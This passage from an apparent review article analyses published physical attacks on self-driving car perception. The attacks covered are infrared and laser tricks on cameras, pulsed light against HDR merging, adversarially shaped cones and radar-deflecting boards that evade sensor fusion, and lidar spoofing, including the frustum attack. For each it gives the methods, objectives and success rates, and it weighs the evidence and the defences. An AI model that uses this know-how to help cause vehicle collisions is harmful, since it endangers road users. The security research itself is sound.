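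The display removes several limits of the laser attack. Its LEDs are much less dangerous to the eye than a laser, and the attacker can leave after installing it. He can also change the pattern remotely, or switch it on for one car and off for the next. But he has to mount a device on or in front of the sign, whereas the laser leaves nothing there. Kühr and colleagues call the display stealthy because its spinning arm looks almost transparent, though a pedestrian could still find the motor.

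For the camera to record the whole pattern, its exposure time t must be at least as long as one turn of the arm:

t ≥ 1/f,

where f is here the number of turns per second. In bright daylight a camera might expose each picture for a thousandth of a second, and the arm would then have to turn 1,000 times a second. The attack is therefore limited to dim light and darkness.

The team tested a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign on 12 trained networks, ten classifiers and two detectors. The table shows how often, counted by video frame, four of the networks failed to recognise the stop sign in stationary indoor tests with the display showing a full disc.

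| Network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small (classifier) | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 (detector) | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kühr and colleagues used the first two networks to choose where on the sign to put the display, so the detector rows show results for a transfer attack. YOLO11 recognised the sign again at 5 metres, which is too late for a car travelling at 30 mph. Faster R-CNN resisted the disc completely, but a pattern of two wedges prevented it from detecting the sign at 20 metres. With the LEDs off and the arm still spinning, the networks recognised the sign correctly in nearly all the images, so the light caused most of the errors.

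For the moving test, the team drove a camera towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and travelling at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames. The team did not test a detector or the car's own sign recognition.

A simple software check looks for overexposed areas surrounded by more strong red and blue than green. It caught 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images. Its false-alarm rate was far lower than the speckle detector's, but this check also depends on how one particular sensor responds to infrared.

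### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of a picture one after another. If each row starts a time r after the row above it and stays exposed for a time T, a very short flash reaches only the rows that are exposed at that moment, which is about

T / r

rows. Suppose a picture has 1,000 rows and r is 0.03 milliseconds. In good light, with an exposure of 1 millisecond, the flash leaves a stripe about 33 rows high. At night, with an exposure of 20 milliseconds, it spreads over about 667 rows. A person sees neither stripe, only a flash.

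*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a stripe to activate a printed patch. A printed patch normally affects every car that passes, so someone is likely to notice it. This one is meant to be harmless until a laser aimed at a particular car's camera puts a coloured stripe across the image. An earlier attack, TPatch, used sound to shake the camera's image stabilisation, but it worked only within about 7 metres.

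In simplified form, the method looks for a patch δ and a stripe s that minimise

α·L_attack(x, δ, s) + β·L_normal(x, δ).

The first term is low when the network makes the desired error with the stripe present, and the second is low when the network behaves normally without the stripe. The weights are α and β. The program alternates between improving the patch with the stripe held fixed and improving the stripe with the patch held fixed. Laser light also scatters inside the lens and leaves irregular ripples across the picture. Liu and colleagues measured these ripples by comparing real frames from before and after the laser came on. On recorded images, optimising the patch and stripe together raised the average success rate from 15.2% to 41.8%, and adding the measured ripples raised it to 94.4%. A trial counted as a success only if the patch worked with the stripe and did nothing without it.

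In the main moving test, the researchers drove a car with a dashcam towards the patch at 5 km/h and ran three detectors on the video. They reported a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, which is the distance between the laser and the car. The patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera. In a stationary test, a patch designed to appear as a stop sign had almost no effect beyond 12 metres.

The 91.9% comes from the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, and it covers only hiding and appearing attacks. Attempts to make a detector mistake one object for another reached 68.7%. Fifty frames last 1.7 seconds, which is long enough for a tracker to accept a false sign, so the measure is reasonable for appearing attacks. A hiding attack usually has to last longer. Over the best 150 frames, hiding still succeeded at least 97% of the time on each detector, while appearing attacks fell to between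 17% and 71%.

Keeping the laser on the camera is harder at higher speeds. Across all usable frames, the hiding attack's success rate fell from 100% at 10 km/h to 84% at 50 km/h, and the appearing attack's fell from 85% to 52%. At 50 km/h, a car 15 metres from a stop sign can barely stop, so even the 84% rate is weak evidence of whether it would have stopped in time. Liu and colleagues tested a complete system, but it was a small robot programmed to stop at stop signs. The attacks worked on it more than 80% of the time.

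The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the target. The method assumes that he has a camera of the same model to practise on. In the driving test, appearing patches designed on either version of YOLO never worked on Faster R-CNN. Software that searches for adversarial patches detected this patch at least 99% of the time once the laser was on, but less than 5% of the time before that, so a road crew using the software to check for tampering would probably miss it.

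### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure can't capture both a dark street and bright headlights, so high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras often take several pictures with different exposure times and merge them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted the merging with a pulsed lamp.

Merging depends on the light staying the same throughout. Suppose a point in the scene has brightness R. An exposure of length T_b then collects R·T_b, and dividing by T_b gives R for every exposure. A steady lamp of strength E adds E·T_b, so every exposure now gives R + E. The picture gets brighter, but the exposures still agree. If the lamp is on for only a time u_b during exposure b, the result is

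R + E·u_b / T_b.

The fraction u_b / T_b can differ between exposures, so they no longer give consistent measurements of the scene's brightness. How the camera then combines them depends on its merging software, which manufacturers keep secret.

Domeke and colleagues compared pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness on seven cameras. Under the pulses, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker. The Wyze also switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulses, but in none of the 20 trials with steady or randomly timed light. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures. On one camera that didn't merge exposures, 27% of frames lost at least half their brightness, so pulsed light must also cause some darkening in ways that don't involve merging exposures.

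The effect needs darkness and a short distance. In simulation it dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at close range.

The vehicle test used a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source program OpenPilot. The lamp was 3 metres in front of the camera. With an object ahead, OpenPilot displayed a red, blocked path when the lamp was off and no path when it was pulsing. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian got brighter.

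Domeke and colleagues say that the path's disappearance from the display doesn't establish a failure of object detection, planning or control. It also doesn't establish that the merging caused the disappearance, because the test in the car only compared having the lamp on with having it off. A steady bright lamp 3 metres away might also have removed the path from the display.

A possible defence is to discard any exposure that is abnormally bright or dark before merging the rest. In software tests, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 trials and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. Every trial corrupted the longest of three exposures, which makes the task easier than it would be on the road. The unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per picture, over three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second.

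### Hardware that would stop these attacks

| Attack | What researchers tested | Moving vehicle? | Hardware change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms | Two commercial driver-assistance systems | Yes | Lidar, for projected people and cars |
| Infrared laser spot | Classifiers and detectors | Yes, up to 13 km/h | Infrared filter |
| Infrared display | Classifiers and detectors | Yes, up to 10 km/h (classifiers only) | Infrared filter |
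| L-HAWK | Classifiers, detectors and a small robot | Yes, up to 50 km/h (detectors only) | Different shutter |
| Pulsed light on merged exposures | Camera images and OpenPilot's display | No | Sensor that captures its exposures at the same time |

The infrared filter has the best evidence behind it. Kühr and colleagues photographed their display with two versions of the same sensor, one with a filter and one without. Two classifiers misread every unfiltered image but read every filtered image correctly. An infrared filter doesn't block visible light, however. When the team built a display with coloured LEDs, blue, cyan and magenta discs succeeded in every frame at all distances from 5 to 20 metres. L-HAWK's main tests used a green laser, which a filter would also let through.

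Liu and colleagues suggest countering the stripe by exposing the rows in random order, which would scatter it across the picture, or by starting each frame at a random row. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would also remove the stripe, although a strong laser could still tint the whole picture or blind the camera. Some newer HDR sensors capture bright and dark areas at the same time, which removes the gap between exposures that the pulsed-lamp attack relies on.

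Lidar would detect nothing solid where a projector had cast an image of a pedestrian onto the road, but the car would also need a rule for when to trust the lidar over the camera. Lidar would help much less with an image of a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a real object and lidar can't detect what the image shows.

Most of these changes require new cameras, so they are of little use to cars already on the road. Filters would also weaken night vision, which is why carmakers left them out. In a car with several forward-facing cameras, carmakers could fit a filter to just one and have the car check each sign against that camera's picture, but the filtered camera would work least well in the dark, when the infrared attacks work best.

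## A 3D-printed traffic cone that camera and lidar both miss

Using lidar to expose a projected pedestrian is an example of sensor fusion as a defence. Such defences assume that an attacker can't fool all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to disprove this assumption with a single object placed on the road. Their method, MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion), alters the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the camera and lidar detectors both miss it.

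Suppose a car brakes for anything that either sensor detects. It fails to brake for a cone only if both detectors miss it, and the chance of that is

P(lidar misses) × P(camera misses, given that lidar misses).

If each detector misses one cone in 20 and the misses are unrelated, the car misses one cone in 400. An attack that makes the camera's detector miss every cone raises that rate only to one in 20. Fusion helps a lot against a sticker, which fools only the camera, but it gives little protection against an object that both detectors almost always miss.

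### One shape for two sensors

A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects the distances that lidar measures. Lasers can add false points to a lidar scan, but nobody had studied whether the same lasers would fool a camera's detector. An attacker could use a different method for each sensor, but would then have to synchronise them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) does this to make a false object appear, using infrared light for the camera and false echoes for the lidar. Its experiments simulate the sensor outputs in software, so they test whether fusion accepts matching false data, but not whether an attacker could produce such data on a road.

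Changing a cone's shape affects both sensors. If the surface has a 2 cm dent, a laser pulse takes slightly longer to return from it, and the lidar records a point 2 cm farther away. The dent also changes the cone's outline and shading in the camera image. Cao and colleagues did not change the colours, because a strange pattern would attract attention and might not print accurately. A slightly misshapen cone looks ordinary because worn and broken cones are common.

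Hitting a normal cone seldom does much damage, but the researchers note that an attacker could make the cone much heavier or use it to conceal another hazard. On the project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, they also explain why an attacker wouldn't simply throw rocks onto the road. Rocks would endanger human drivers too, whereas people can see the altered cone and only the driving software misses it. This difference makes the attack worth studying for computer scientists, but it doesn't make the attack more likely than a thrown rock.

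### Moving the vertices

The program starts with a mesh, a computer model of a normal cone built from small flat faces that meet at points called vertices. It moves the vertices slightly, then places the altered cone in a recorded road scene and simulates what each sensor would record. It traces the lidar's laser beams to the points where they would hit the cone, and draws the cone into the camera's photograph. It accounts for each sensor's position on the car, so the image and the lidar point cloud show the same object in the same place.

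Let S be the normal mesh and S′ the altered one. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the S′ that minimises

E_t [ c_L( t(S′) ) + c_C( t(S′) ) ] + λ·R(S′, S), subject to Δ(S′, S) ≤ ε.

Here c_L and c_C are the lidar and camera detectors' confidence that an object is where the cone stands. The function t shifts and turns the cone at random, and E_t is the average over many such positions, as in expectation over transformation. R, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps the surface smooth enough to print and stops the cone from sinking into the road. Δ is the farthest any vertex has moved along any axis. The team capped it at 2 cm in the main tests.

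Apollo and Autoware, the driving systems that the team attacked, combine the detectors' results using hand-written rules that are hard to optimise through. The attack instead optimises the sum of the two detectors' confidences, since the rules can't restore a cone that neither detector reports.

One step in the lidar processing also gets in the way. To save time, many lidar detectors divide the space around the car into box-shaped cells and work with summaries, such as the number of points in each cell. A point is either in a cell or not. Moving it by a millimetre usually changes nothing, and when it crosses a boundary the count jumps by one, so the optimiser can't tell which way to move the surface. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep curve. If a point is at distance d from the centre of a cell of length L, measured along one axis, its value is

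½ − ½·tanh( μ(d − L/2) ),

which is near 1 inside the cell and near 0 outside. The constant μ sets the steepness. Multiplying the values for the three axes gives the point's membership of the cell, and adding up the memberships gives a count that changes smoothly.

Ordinary linear interpolation would also produce a smooth count, but a less accurate one. In the paper's example, a point inside a cell gets a membership of 0.504 from interpolation and 1.0 from the steep curve. But the curve can be too steep. In a test on 20 scenes, making μ ten times larger cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 60%, probably because the curve then behaved almost like the original jump. Making μ ten times smaller cut the rate to 75%.

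### Results in recorded scenes

For the main test, the team used KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and three objects: a cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. They chose 100 scenes for each object, each with one camera image and one lidar scan, and used software to add the object 7 metres ahead of the car. The systems had detected the normal version of the object in every scene. A trial counted as a success only if the camera and lidar detectors both missed the altered version.

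Pairing each of two lidar detectors with each of two camera detectors gave four combinations. The attack hid the cone and the bench in all 100 scenes on each combination tested, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. The optimisation mattered, because random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes.

The paper gives 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph. That requires a deceleration of about 8.9 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop, and allows no time to react. A car would need to detect the cone earlier, so the team also tested it at 5 to 35 metres, and the attack succeeded in more than 95% of these trials. But the paper doesn't report how often the detectors found a normal cone at the longer distances. According to the project page, the attack exploits detectors' general difficulty with small objects, so they might have missed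 some normal cones too.

Toy cars designed for one combination of camera and lidar detectors succeeded on the others about 75% of the time on average. That average needs some caution because, with two detectors of each kind, two-thirds of the possible transfers change only one detector. An attack on a company's private software would probably face two unfamiliar networks, trained on different data. The team says that two driving systems may be too few for any general conclusion.

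To find out whether people would notice the cone, the team showed pictures of it to 105 drivers online. About 60% accepted it as a valid traffic cone, and roughly the same share accepted the normal one. Since about 40% rejected even the normal cone, the pictures were probably not realistic enough to be good evidence of what drivers would notice on a road.

### Real sensors and a simulated crash

| Test | Object | Sensors | Result |
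|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | Cube, full size | Lidar only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Laboratory | Cone, less than one-sixth of full size | Camera and lidar | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions, or 17 of 20 in a transfer attack |
| Driving simulator | Cone, full size | Simulated camera and lidar | Collision in 100 of 100 drives |

The team's only test of a full-size object with a real car used lidar alone, so it did not show camera and lidar missing the same object. The team lost access to its test vehicle early in the project, after testing only a 75 cm cube printed to look like an odd rock. Someone drove the car around the cube by hand while the lidar recorded. The detector found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames, so the shape made a very large difference. The project page describes the cube as undetected by both sensors, but the paper reports only lidar results,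 and an earlier demonstration page, *3D Adversarial Object against MSF-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, confirms that the team used only lidar.

The full-size cone exists only in software, because printing one a metre high takes an industrial machine. For the laboratory test, the team printed a small cone, put it on a paper road and scaled up the lidar measurements. The attack succeeded at 18 of the 19 positions where the system had detected a normal cone, and the transfer attack succeeded at 14 of 16. But the cone stood at a scaled distance of only 3 to 3.5 metres, where the system detected normal cones best. A car at 25 mph is far too close to stop at that distance, so the only test with both real sensors did not cover the distances at which detection would be useful.

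Distance also matters for the lidar. If its beams are 0.4 degrees apart, neighbouring points on an object are about 5 cm apart at 7 metres and 21 cm apart at 30 metres. At the longer distance, most of the small dents fall between the beams. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AE-Morpher*, using another group's method for shaping objects that hide a car from lidar. They made 200 objects for each of two lidar detectors. At 15 metres, all of the objects worked in the digital test, but only 46% of those made for one detector and 58% of those made for the other worked in a driving simulator.

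This suggests that attacks will succeed less often on a road than in software, although it isn't a replication of MSF-ADV, which averages over positions and which *AE-Morpher* describes as proven mainly on small objects. The drop in success may be reversible. When the team rebuilt the objects with flat surfaces that the beams were more likely to hit, 84% and 80% of them worked.

In simulation, Apollo drove a car at 30 km/h along a single-lane road with the cone in the middle. The car stopped for a normal cone every time and hit the altered one every time. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, which rules out occasional misses that the tracker or planner could have corrected. However, the 100 drives used the same cone and road, with only small random variations, so they are closer to one repeated scene than to 100 separate tests.

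Later accounts tend not to separate these stages clearly. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports a success rate of over 90% "in real-world driving scenarios", but these were recorded scenes with the object added in software. *Demo* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents the cube, the small cone and the simulated crash again. No published study appears to have repeated the attack with a full-size object and both sensors.

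### What the attacker needs, and what the car lacked

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs to know the internals of the car's neural networks, as well as have camera images and lidar scans from the chosen road. Someone who owned the car might be able to submit inputs to its software and read the results without knowing those internals. The team simulated this with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm succeeded in only 9% of scenes after trying twice as many shapes as MSF-ADV. An outsider attacking a robotaxi would have to rely on transfer, where a shape designed to fool one system also fools another.

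The detectors were also the open-source ones available around 2020. Apollo's later version 7.0, which *AE-Morpher* used, includes a different lidar detector called PointPillars. The 100% success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on newer networks, though they aren't necessarily safer.

A car might also have an automatic emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes fail to prevent 60% of crashes, and that a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. The 60% is weak evidence here, because the news report they cite is about ordinary passenger cars braking for pedestrians. They argue more convincingly that driving software shouldn't depend on a backup to avoid obstacles in plain view. Still, the simulation didn't include a backup, and one that worked even half the time would prevent many of the collisions.

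The attacked fusion didn't use radar either. The team points out that ten fusion designs from leading conferences between 2017 and 2019 all combined only camera and lidar. They thought adding radar might make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out, because changing an object's shape also changes its radar echoes.

### Hiding a car from three sensors

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues describe radar as widely used in autonomous cars and attack camera, lidar and radar together. They hid a whole car using small flat boards with a metal surface and a printed colour pattern.

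The pattern disturbs the camera's detector, as a sticker would. In the lidar scan, the board adds some points and blocks others that would have come from the hidden car. The metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, so a tilted board sends them off to the side instead of back to the radar. Radar software discards echoes below a certain strength so that the self-driving car doesn't keep braking for reflections from trees and lamp posts. The board therefore doesn't need to cover the whole hidden car, only enough of it to bring its echo below that threshold.

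The program looks for the boards that minimise

M + αN + βA,

where M is the system's confidence that the car is there, N is the number of boards and A is their total area. The weights α and β favour fewer and smaller boards. For rule-based fusion, M is the sum of the three detectors' separate confidences, as in MSF-ADV. The position of the boards had a large effect on all three sensors and was almost the only thing that mattered for the lidar. The angle mainly affected the radar, and the colours affected only the camera. The program could therefore settle the positions first and adjust the rest afterwards.

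Zhu and colleagues tested the attack with a real car carrying all three sensors. They drove it towards another car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres, while two drones each held a board. The two boards had a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre.

| Share of frames in which the car was detected | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the boards (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
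| With the boards (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% |

All three sensors missed the car in 90% of frames. No sensor detected it from more than 15 metres away. At least one sensor detected it in 5% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and in 24% between 5 and 10 metres. At the 24% rate, if frames were independent, a tracker that needs six detections in a row would have about a 0.02% chance of getting them on any one attempt. The chance would be higher if detections clustered together, but at that distance there is very little room left to stop.

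The team fed the results into Apollo's planner to see how a driving system would respond. The planner stopped the car 8 metres short of the other car when the boards were absent, but drove into it in both scenes tested when they were present. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the cone, because real sensors failed together in a full-size test, at distances that matter for braking. It doesn't show a car driving itself into an obstacle, however, because a person drove during the recording and the planner worked from the data afterwards.

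The attack was again white-box, and the team computed the boards for a specific car on a specific stretch of road. They tested speeds of up to 20 mph. Hovering drones would also attract attention, although the team argues that the drones need to stay for only a few seconds. In another test, the team mounted the boards on the car itself, disguised as an advertisement and part of a roof sign. Each sensor then detected the car in at most 6% of frames.

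In software tests on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that places a specially shaped object on the car's roof. It reduced camera detections to 1% and lidar detections to 51%, but the radar detected the car every time, so the attack never succeeded against all three sensors. Radar therefore makes it hard to hide a car using shape alone. It may help less with a plastic cone, which reflects radar much more weakly.

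Cao and colleagues attacked only rule-based fusion and left learned fusion for later. Zhu and colleagues tested their boards on six learned systems, again in software, and detection fell from 100% of scenes to between 0% and 10%. Most of these systems relied heavily on one sensor, so an attacker may not have to fool the others. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, depended mostly on lidar, while a camera-radar system called RRPN depended almost entirely on radar. A rule-based system gave all three sensors similar weight, so it should be harder to defeat through one of them.

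### Defences and the makers' replies

MSF-ADV has to defeat both detectors, so a defender needs to fix only one of them. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of filtering the sensor data before detection. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, worked best. It lowered the attack's success rate to 66% without making the system miss normal cones, but heavier smoothing did make it miss them. An attacker who knows about the filter can probably design around it.

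Retraining YOLO v3, one of the camera detectors, with altered benches among its training images cut the attack's success rate to 69%. A faster version of adversarial training, which generated weaker attacks, only reduced it to 95%. The team couldn't retrain Apollo's own detectors because their training data isn't public. Zhu and colleagues retrained their system to be less sensitive to objects in the positions their attack uses, and the success rate fell to 50%. None of these defences made the system worse at detecting normal objects, but missing an obstacle half the time is still a serious danger.

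Cao and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, adding cameras and lidars at different points on the car, since a shape that escapes detection from one viewpoint may be detected from another.

Neither team tried the simpler check of looking for any solid group of lidar points standing above the road. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers behind MSF-ADV, told UCI that an ordinary object can be "maliciously shaped to become invisible" to camera and lidar detection. The lidar still records points from the cone, but the network fails to recognise them as an obstacle. The simpler check wouldn't need to recognise a cone. It would also react to spray and drifting plastic bags, so it might brake too often if it controlled the brakes directly. But a cone stays in the same place from one scan to the next, which gives the car time to slow down before deciding whether to stop.

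By 18 May 2021, the MSF-ADV team had reported the attack to 31 companies that develop or test autonomous vehicles, and 19 had replied. According to the project page, most were still investigating whether it affected them, and some had met the team to discuss it. The page doesn't report that any company found its cars vulnerable or ruled the attack out.

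## False lidar echoes

Lidar spoofing changes the points that the sensor records, whereas the misshapen cone fooled the detector that processes those points. An attacker shines laser pulses into the sensor, which records them as reflections of its own light. The first such attacks on driving software made false obstacles appear on an empty road, and later ones removed real pedestrians and cars from the point cloud.

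### From delay to distance

If the reflection of a lidar's infrared pulse returns after a time t, the light has travelled to the object and back, so the object's distance is

d = c·t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. A car 30 metres ahead returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. This distance and the direction in which the lidar fired give one point.

A lidar's receiver responds to any laser of the right wavelength. If an attacker's pulse arrives 60 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 9 metres away. The attacker can move that point closer or farther by changing the delay, but only along the line on which the lidar fired.

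A false pulse adds a point where the lidar's own pulse would have hit nothing. Where there is a real object, a false pulse stronger than the real echo replaces the real point, because common spinning lidars keep only the strongest return by default (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022, *You Can't See Me*).

An attacker 20 metres away who sends back each pulse he receives can't make a false object appear closer than that. The lidar's light takes 67 nanoseconds to reach him, and his takes another 67 to return. To make an object appear closer, he has to predict when the lidar will fire next. This is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed sequence.

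### From false obstacles to missing pedestrians

According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), the first attack, in 2015, simply sent the lidar's pulses back to it. A synchronised attack, which predicts when the lidar will fire, followed in 2017 but could place only about ten false points.

Researchers first used spoofing against driving software in 2019, in an attack called Adv-LiDAR. They could spoof about 60 points by then, but *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that the neural network processing the point cloud still made spoofing difficult. The team therefore used full knowledge of the network in Baidu's Apollo to arrange the points. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes the result as a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car.

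*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of fake points to 200 and removed the need to know the network's internals. A car just ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, while one far away or mostly hidden returns few. The attack copied these sparse patterns and placed them close to the self-driving car, where detectors still classified them as cars.

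Cao and colleagues then hid real objects from the driving software. Lidars measure very short distances poorly, so the sensor or the software discards any point closer than a minimum distance, such as 90 centimetres in Apollo for one common Velodyne lidar. The team timed strong laser pulses to look like reflections from within that distance. The lidar kept the false return instead of the real one, and the software then discarded the false one as too close.

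The attack covered a sector up to 45 degrees wide. At distance d, a sector with angle θ has a width of

w = 2d·sin(θ/2),

which is about 7.7 metres at a distance of 10 metres, or roughly two traffic lanes. With the target car driving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%, apparently counted by lidar scan. In three systems that combine lidar with a camera, the detection rate fell by 43% to 76%, although the attack didn't touch the camera image. A clear picture of a pedestrian is of limited use if the fusion software needs lidar points before it reports one.

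### The frustum attack

Fusion stops simple injections fairly well. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the 200-point attack in software on systems that also use a camera. Three systems generally detected the false car less than 5% of the time, because the camera image showed nothing there. A fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

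To get past the camera, the team used a real car as cover. An object's size in the image depends on its real size divided by its distance, so a small car nearby and a larger one farther away can fill the same rectangle. A car's apparent size therefore gives only a rough idea of its distance, and the rectangle around a detected car corresponds to a pyramid of space extending away from the camera. A section of such a pyramid is called a frustum.

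The frustum attack puts false points inside this pyramid, in front of the real car or behind it. The camera correctly reports a car in that direction, but the false points give the car the wrong distance. This suits a spoofer because distance along the beam is the easiest thing to change and the hardest for a single camera to check.

In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. The team added 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 metres behind it, and the system Frustum PointNet reported the car there instead. The system allows only one object per rectangle, so the false car replaced the real one.

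Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight algorithms. PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR use only lidar, while Frustum PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet, AVOD, EPNet and Apollo also use a camera. They tested Apollo separately and simulated over 75 million attacks on the other seven, using the KITTI recordings. For each car an algorithm had detected, they placed between 2 and 200 false points anywhere from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it.

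For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a false car. At 35 metres, at least one combination also hid the real car about half the time, on every algorithm except EPNet. The smallest number of points that worked usually averaged below 20, and a random cluster worked about as well as points arranged in a car's outline.

These figures, including the near-100% one, describe the best of many attempts on each car. An attacker on a road would have to choose one combination without knowing which would work, so the success rate would be lower. It might not be much lower, because false cars appeared across a wide range of distances and numbers of points.

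### Tracking and braking

A false car also has to get past the tracker. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position from its earlier movement. Let z be the difference between the predicted and the detected position, and Q its expected covariance, which describes how large such differences normally are. The tracker accepts the new detection if

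zᵀ·Q⁻¹·z ≤ τ,

with the threshold τ set so that about 99% of genuine detections pass. A sudden jump fails this test, so the attacker has to move the false points gradually.

In the first scenario, the real car was stopped 35 metres away at a junction. The attacker injected ten clusters over two seconds, and the tracker accepted detections from eight of them. The resulting track showed a car accelerating towards the self-driving car, with a collision predicted in just over one second.

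The second scenario was adaptive cruise control on a motorway. Five clusters over one second made the car ahead appear to pull away when it was keeping the same distance. Cruise control would probably speed up in response, but the test ended with the tracker's prediction and didn't include a vehicle.

To test Apollo, the team recorded camera and lidar data in a driving simulator, added false points in front of a real car, and ran Apollo on the altered recording. Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane. The team then replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. They had also wanted to test false points behind the car, where detectors are more vulnerable, but Apollo was almost unable to make evasive manoeuvres.

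The physical tests were much more limited. The team moved a cluster of false points back and forth behind a real car, but the spoofer and the lidar under attack both stood still. The attack would matter most against a moving self-driving car, and the team hadn't shown that they could keep the laser aimed at one.

### What newer lidars change

Almost all of this work used one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues tested nine, six of them newer, and found that several assumptions from earlier papers no longer held.

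With better equipment, the team injected over 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to draw a complete car. This contradicted the assumption that a spoofer can add only a few points and must therefore exploit a weakness in the detector. The team also tested the assumption that an attacker can place points in any pattern. Of the seven lidars on which it measured injection, only the VLP-16 allowed this. The later VLP-32c fires two beams at once, so false points came in pairs at the same distance.

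Most of the newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. If the attacker's prediction is wrong by Δt, his point is wrong by

Δd = c·Δt / 2.

A timing variation of 0.3 microseconds, as in the Livox Horizon, can move a point by up to 45 metres. The Hesai XT32 uses a pulse fingerprint instead. It appears to send two pulses per measurement and accept a reflection only if the gap between the pulses is correct.

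Random timing cut the injection attack's average success rate from 80–100%, depending on the detector, to 16–34% in simulated scenes with a false car up to 14 metres ahead. The training data made an even larger difference. PointPillars trained on Apollo's data detected the false car in 10% of attacks on average, but the same network trained on nuScenes detected it every time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also made real cars harder to hide. A carmaker choosing training data may therefore have to accept more false detections to miss fewer real cars, or vice versa.

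The 2022 removal attack also depended on predicting when the lidar would fire, so it doesn't work on these newer sensors. Sato and colleagues replaced it with high-frequency removal, which sends so many pulses that at least one interferes with each measurement. The real points jump to random distances and the object's shape disappears. In an outdoor test with stationary cars, the attack hid five cars from Apollo's detector for over ten seconds.

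They then applied the measured effects to a simulated car that was running Apollo and driving at 40 km/h towards a parked car. The table shows the results when the attack began 18 metres away.

| Lidar | Protection | Real points removed in the laboratory | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 5,358 | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | Two beams at once | 8,778 | 10 of 10 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 4,108 | 10 of 10 |
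| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 0 of 10 |

Random timing therefore gave no protection against these collisions, even though it had reduced the attack's success on individual scans. The fingerprint worked much better. The attack still hid the car from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of scans with the XT32, but the tracker probably kept track of the car through the scans the detector missed.

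The Ouster OS1-32 also looked very resistant, losing only 28 points, but the team had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. An attacker with a matching laser might do much better.

Sato and colleagues didn't test the frustum attack on these sensors. Random timing should make it harder, since false points that land tens of metres from their target are unlikely to form a cluster. The fingerprint seems to offer less protection, because Sato and colleagues estimate that about 100 points of a chosen pattern could still get through on the XT32, and the frustum attack often needed fewer than 20.

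### Tests at 60 km/h

Earlier spoofing tests had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. Many of the same researchers later built a roadside device that tracks the lidar by the infrared light it emits, and used it on a car approaching from 110 metres away at up to 60 km/h (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025).

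The tests took place on a straight, flat private road. A person drove the car, and a pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The team used high-frequency removal on the Horizon and developed a stronger version for the Hesai AT128, which has a pulse fingerprint.

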